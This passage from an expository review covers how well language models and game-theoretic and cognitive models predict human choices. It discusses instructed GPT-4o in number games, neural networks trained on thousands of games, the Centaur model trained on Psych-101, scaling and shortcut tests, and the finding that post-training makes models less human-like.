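But it did only 1.22 times better than treating every number as equally likely, which means that the other three methods did worse than that baseline. Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model were also better than the instructed model at picking out the single most likely number, but they had worse probability scores because their predictions were too confident.

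The value of $\varepsilon$ can determine whether a theory predicts better than equal probabilities. Suppose a game has 12 options, and people choose the one a theory predicts 30% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the theory gives people's choices only 0.64 times as much probability, on average, as equal probabilities would. With $\varepsilon = 0.75$, it gives them about 1.2 times as much, which is roughly the instructed model's result. In Manning and Horton's own checks, the instructed model's advantage over equilibrium was 2.5 times at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but only 1.2 times at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the highest value they tried. Equilibrium might therefore have come close to the instructed model with a better estimate of how often people depart from equilibrium, though that estimate would have to come from other games.

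The cognitive hierarchy model may have been at a disadvantage too. Manning and Horton added this comparison after registering their plan, and set $\tau$ to 1.5 because they had no data from the new games. But Arad and Rubinstein had estimated a value of 2.36 using data from the basic 11–20 game, the same data that determined the language model's weights. Using that value would have based both methods on the same human data.

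### How far the guarantee reaches

Because Manning and Horton drew the games at random, they can give a margin of error for the average advantage across the whole family, including the games nobody played. They adapt the framework that Andrews and colleagues used for transfer error. The framework still works when the games differ greatly, but the margin is wider. Testing many games with a few people each is also more useful, because adding players to the same game provides little information about how the methods would do in other games.

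The guarantee applies only to this family of games, in which two people in identical positions each choose a number once. It would not cover a bargaining game or an auction. The weights also reflect how GPT-4o, released in 2024, interprets the instructions, so another model would probably need new weights.

Manning and Horton also tested the method on a different kind of decision, using games about sharing money. In the instructions, they gave the player ratings from 1 to 10 for self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern for the total payout. They fitted these ratings to six published dictator games and tested them on 20 published two-stage games. The average error in the predicted share of people choosing an option fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for the player who moved first, and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the other player.

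In eight new three-player games with 494 participants, the prediction error fell from 0.259 to 0.206, or by about a fifth. Ratings for swimming ability, taxidermy and a television show did not reduce it. The method helped much less in the new games than in the published ones, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

All of these tests concern decisions that people make without feedback, and their behavior can change quickly once they see results. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average is typically between 20 and 35 at first, but moves close to the equilibrium of zero if the same group keeps playing. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares people with language models in repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and concludes that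 even leading models are not reliable substitutes for human players.

### Neural networks trained on thousands of games

Manning and Horton had no large set of similar games on which to train a conventional neural network. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) describes such a set for simpler games, in which each player chooses between two options and a table shows what both players earn in each of the four possible outcomes. The researchers generated 2,416 of these games and recorded 93,460 choices. Participants played 20 games each, always with a new partner and without learning the results, so their choices were also first moves.

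A network trained on these choices predicted held-out games better than any existing theory. Zhu and colleagues then measured how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each theory could achieve.

| Model | Share of the network's improvement (%) |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22 |
| Level 1 with random errors and risk aversion, same parameters in every game | 82 |
| Level 2 with risk aversion, error rates that depend on the game | 96 |
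| Mix of levels with risk aversion, mix and error rates that depend on the game | 97 |

The errors follow the Boltzmann formula, applied to the expected utility of each option. The 82% model uses one value of the reliability parameter $\beta$ for every game, while the last two models use a small network to estimate $\beta$ from the payoffs.

A fixed theory therefore captured most of what the network had learned, and it missed most of the rest because it assumed that people are equally reliable in every game. But people made more errors in some games than in others, for instance when the options involved difficult trade-offs or when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with new participants. People took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the index,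 although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

The results also bear on whether people differ mainly in how far they reason or in how many mistakes they make. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that a language model has to reproduce the mix of reasoning levels, rather than random errors, to match the distribution of human choices. In Zhu and colleagues' games, allowing for a mix of levels added only one percentage point once the error rates could vary. That may be because these games have only two options, whereas the 11–20 game has a different number for each level. With two options, players at different levels often make the same choice, and when they don't, the difference can look like random error.

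The fixed theories did much better here than in Manning and Horton's test, partly because Zhu and colleagues fitted the parameters to thousands of choices in similar games. Their 500 new games also came from the same generator as the originals, with new payoffs but the same structure. The network takes exactly eight payoffs as input, so it cannot predict choices in a game with 15 options. A language model can take as input the rules of any game that can be described in words.

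## Language models trained on psychology experiments and tested on new ones

Manning and Horton changed only the instructions they gave GPT-4o. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) changed a language model itself by training it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested the resulting model, Centaur, on experiments outside its training data.

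Like the model that failed in unfamiliar kitchens, Centaur is a behavior-cloning model. But it starts from a language model trained on a huge amount of text, and its human data cover far more kinds of situations. If flexible models mainly need enough varied data, Centaur should do well.

### From transcripts to predictions

Binz and colleagues built a collection called Psych-101 by writing out each participant's whole session as text. Each transcript begins with the instructions and then gives, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what feedback they received. The experiments cover topics such as gambling, memory, planning and sorting objects into categories.

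Training started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word in a text, so it can also assign them to the next key a participant presses in a transcript of an experiment. The training minimized the negative log-likelihood of the keys people had pressed and ignored errors in predicting the rest of the text.

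The researchers kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained small additions to them, called adapters. If a layer of the network multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Training changes only $L_1$ and $L_2$, and $\alpha$ scales their contribution. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, $W$ has about 67 million entries. $L_1$ has 8 columns and $L_2$ has 8 rows, so together they have about 131,000 entries. The adapters increased the model's parameter count by 0.15%, and training took about five days on a single processor.

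### New stories, options and subjects

Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on new participants in experiments it had been trained on, comparing it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models. Most of the 14, including a version of prospect theory, are structured models that psychologists developed for particular kinds of experiments. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than these models did in all but one experiment.

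The next three tests used experiments that were missing from Psych-101:

- **A new cover story.** In the two-step task, participants choose between two spaceships, which usually fly to different planets, and then choose again on the planet to look for treasure. The task distinguishes people who repeat whatever paid off from people who consider which spaceship leads where. In the test version, magic carpets replaced the spaceships.
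- **A third option.** Participants repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs, so they have to balance trying new ones against sticking with a good one. Psych-101 contains versions with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three.
- **A new subject.** Participants answered logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test. Psych-101 contains no experiments on logical reasoning.

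| Average error per response | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | – |

An error of 0.42 means that Centaur assigned people's choices a probability of about 66% on average (geometric mean). The cognitive model assigned them 38%, barely more than the 33% from guessing among three options.

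This result is the opposite of the lottery result, where economic theories were safer than machine learning when the questions changed. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model's parameters to the most similar training experiment and reused them for the new one, much as Train kept his weights for BART. The parameters from a two-option task worked badly with three options.

The comparison favored Centaur in one respect. Each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for all participants. Centaur's input includes everything a participant has done so far in the session, so it can adapt to that person, for instance to someone who rarely tries new options. A fairer comparison would have used a cognitive model that updated its parameters during the session, as Laidlaw and Dragan's policy distribution updates its policies.

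Centaur was usually given the participant's own earlier choices, so it had some human data from the target environment. To forecast an experiment that nobody has run, it would have to generate every choice itself. Binz and colleagues had it do this in three experiments. In one, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, but that experiment was in the training data.

The logic test was also less new to Centaur than it seems. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that Psych-101 includes a grammar test from the same study as the logic test, in which people answered multiple-choice questions and assessed themselves. If the logic test had a similar format, Centaur may have improved on Llama partly because it had been trained on that format.

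Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted people well in six further experiments, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic games. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur on tasks less like its training data, using nine studies in which people read computer code and, for example, worked out its output or rated its readability. Centaur's predictions were closer than Llama's to the distribution of people's answers. This is good evidence that some of what Centaur learned carries over to quite different tasks, though a comparison with Llama alone doesn't show whether a structured model would have done better.

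### Larger models on unseen experiments

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Their main comparison uses eight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models that can all read equally long transcripts. They tested the models on new participants in familiar experiments and on eighteen unseen experiments from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

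| Average error | Familiar, before training | Familiar, after | Unseen, before training | Unseen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Centaur, 70 billion | – | 0.52 | – | 0.82 |

After training, model size hardly mattered on familiar experiments. The eight models' errors ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537, and with larger adapters even the smallest Qwen3 model matched Centaur. On the unseen experiments, errors ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and a Qwen3 model ten times as large as another had an error 0.104 lower, almost the same advantage as before training. A researcher who compared the models only on familiar experiments would have had little reason to choose a large one.

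All fourteen trained models did better on familiar experiments than the best untrained one, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. On unseen experiments, only the three largest trained Qwen3 models did. Training on human choices lowered the average error on unseen experiments for each of the eight main models, but the small ones had such high errors before training that they still did worse than a large untrained model.

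Some failures also don't show up in the averages. In the Stroop task, where the meaning of a color word can conflict with its ink color, training raised the error of the second-smallest Qwen3 model from 0.28 to 0.63.

The benefit of size depended on the kind of experiment. In four experiments where people learned which options were rewarded, the smallest Qwen3 model got 32% of the way from guessing to perfect prediction, and the largest got 38%. In seven experiments on subjects such as language, attention and arithmetic, the figures were 28% and 49%. Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, so the larger models probably did better on the other subjects because of what they had learned from ordinary text.

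Parameter count alone does not determine how well a model transfers. Centaur's average error on the unseen experiments was slightly higher than that of a newer Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but Centaur narrowly did best when Oh and Gobet left out three experiments with numerical or mixed answers. They had no cognitive models for the unseen experiments, so they could compare the language models with each other but not with a theory.

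Oh and Gobet also varied the amount of training data by changing the number of participants in each of the 160 experiments. Each doubling helped less than the one before, and the last reduced the largest model's error on familiar experiments by only 0.008. They did not test whether training on more kinds of experiments would improve predictions for unseen ones, which is the more important question for forecasting behavior in a new setting.

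Training on the wrong kind of human data can make predictions much worse. Another team had trained a language model, Socrates, on 2.9 million responses from social science survey experiments. When Oh and Gobet tested its two versions on Psych-101, the average errors were 8.65 and 15.07, compared with 0.98 for guessing. These errors mean that Socrates assigned almost no probability to the keys people pressed, perhaps because it had learned to answer in a different format.

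### The dispute over shortcuts

A model can predict choices without using any information about the task. Someone who has pressed the left key ten times in a row will often press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Oh and Gobet describe two 2025 studies that raised this concern about Centaur. Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's accuracy survived when it was given only the participant's earlier choices. Liu and Ding found that it lost little accuracy when they removed the task instructions. Each study covered only four experiments.

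Oh and Gobet repeated the test with their eight main models on 27 experiments, removing the information in stages. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - E_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - E_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, so $\ln k$ is the error from guessing. The two $E$ terms are the model's errors with the changed and the original transcript. If there are two options and the error rises from 0.44 to 0.48, then $R = (0.69 - 0.48)/(0.69 - 0.44)$, or 0.84.

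| What the transcript contained | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No task instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words in place of stimuli and feedback, such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the participant's choices | −0.26 |

The small loss from removing the instructions confirms Liu and Ding's result. The much larger loss at the next stage, when the stimuli and feedback were masked, is strong evidence that the models use what participants saw and what happened after each choice. This masking removed about 96% of the original advantage over guessing. Oh and Gobet report the loss as 75.7% of the learned information because they calculate it as a share of the whole drop from 1.00 to −0.26.

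The experiment probably overstates how much the models need this information. A model that had merely lost information could still give every option the same probability, which would make $R$ zero. The negative values suggest that the altered transcripts, which were unlike anything in training, caused the models to make wrong predictions. Retraining the models on the altered transcripts would give a better estimate of how much the choices alone can predict. In the two tasks that Xie and Zhu had also examined, earlier choices predicted later ones well.

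Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order carries no information, and shuffling barely changed the predictions. Shuffling did change them, as it should, in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

These tests don't show whether a model can follow the instructions of a new experiment. A model tested on a familiar experiment has been trained on many similar sessions and can recognize the task from the trials alone, so removing the instructions reduces its accuracy only slightly. Lehmen and colleagues' results are more relevant, because none of the programming tasks were in Psych-101. Centaur benefited more than Llama did from information about the task and relied less on participants' earlier answers.

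### Why assistants predict people less well

A base model continues a text. Developers post-train it to make an assistant that follows requests and solves problems, like the chatbots most people use. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions using Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,000 people.

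Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every direct comparison. The effect, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference in average error divided by the spread of the errors), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family they have grown with each generation, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models have become better at predicting people.

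Assistants were also less accurate than base models at predicting which option people chose. Being too certain of the most common answer would not explain this on its own, because it should leave accuracy about the same. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training for correct answers removes the human errors and rules of thumb that base models pick up from text.

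This matters for the choice of model, because most earlier studies that used language models in place of people used assistants, such as GPT-4o, which Manning and Horton instructed. A more capable new assistant does not necessarily predict people better.

A common remedy is to tell the model whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues put an interview before each transcript that gave details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. The effect on predictions for individuals was negligible, between −0.02 and 0.02. It stayed small even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behavior. Such descriptions may still help match the distribution of answers in a population, which this test did not measure.

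On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, so further training does not in itself make predictions worse. The average effect was 0.28, larger than the average loss from any kind of post-training in the study. Whether further training helps depends on whether it rewards human answers or correct ones.

### Prediction without a theory of cognition

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that a theory of cognition has to include hypotheses about mechanisms, such as how people store and retrieve memories, and that Centaur includes none. They also argue that Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that people never show. For example, a language model could learn from invented data that memories of events become easier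 to recall over time, which no serious theory of memory allows.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), by the same team, argues that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, which is to continue a story about a participant.

A forecaster can accept much of this, because an accurate continuation of the story is what a forecast needs. The criticism about impossible patterns is more relevant. A theory that rules out some behavior also rules it out in a new experiment, whereas Centaur has only its training data and Llama's background knowledge to keep it from predicting that behavior. Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur is given text descriptions of experiments in which people may have looked at pictures or responded under time pressure. Nobody had given people the text versions to check whether they would respond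 the same way.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether Centaur's predictions require training on human choices. They gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit does not show that a model thinks as people do. The result also suggests that forecasters may sometimes be able to use a good description of the task in place of human data, but it concerns only one well-known task.

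Centaur can also help researchers improve a theory. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Given the transcripts, the language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

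They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\,(x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.25x_3 + 0.125x_4) + (1-\sigma)(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$$

Each $x$ is an expert's rating, 1 for good and 0 for bad, ordered from the most reliable expert to the least. Suppose only the first expert likes product A, and only the second and third like product B. The strict rule always picks B. With $\sigma = 0.9$, A scores 1 and B scores 0.875, so the new model favors A. With $\sigma = 0.5$, B scores 1.375 and the model favors B. The Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities. On a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, the new model, which has two adjustable parameters, did about as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion (71.7 versus 72.5). The strict rule scored 181.7.

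GeCCo, a method that Rmus and colleagues published in 2025, automates more of this work. As Oh and Gobet describe it, a language model reads behavioral data and writes a small cognitive model as a Python function with adjustable parameters. A standard algorithm fits the parameters, and the language model receives the resulting score and tries again, for ten rounds in each of five runs. The score is the Bayesian information criterion, which is better when lower:

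$$\text{BIC} = m\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $m$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of choices and $L$ the probability the model gives all the choices together. With 200 choices, an extra parameter is worthwhile only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than about 2.6. ROTE also has a language model write programs, but its programs describe one person's routine, while GeCCo's describe how people in general decide or learn.

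Oh and Gobet report that GeCCo's programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handcrafted models in experiments on decisions, learning, planning and working memory. The programs are short enough to read, and GeCCo produces them without training the language model. However, it fits the programs' parameters to choices from the same experiment it is predicting. To predict an experiment that nobody has run, a researcher would have to take the parameters from a similar one, as Binz and colleagues did for the cognitive model that performed poorly when a third option was added.
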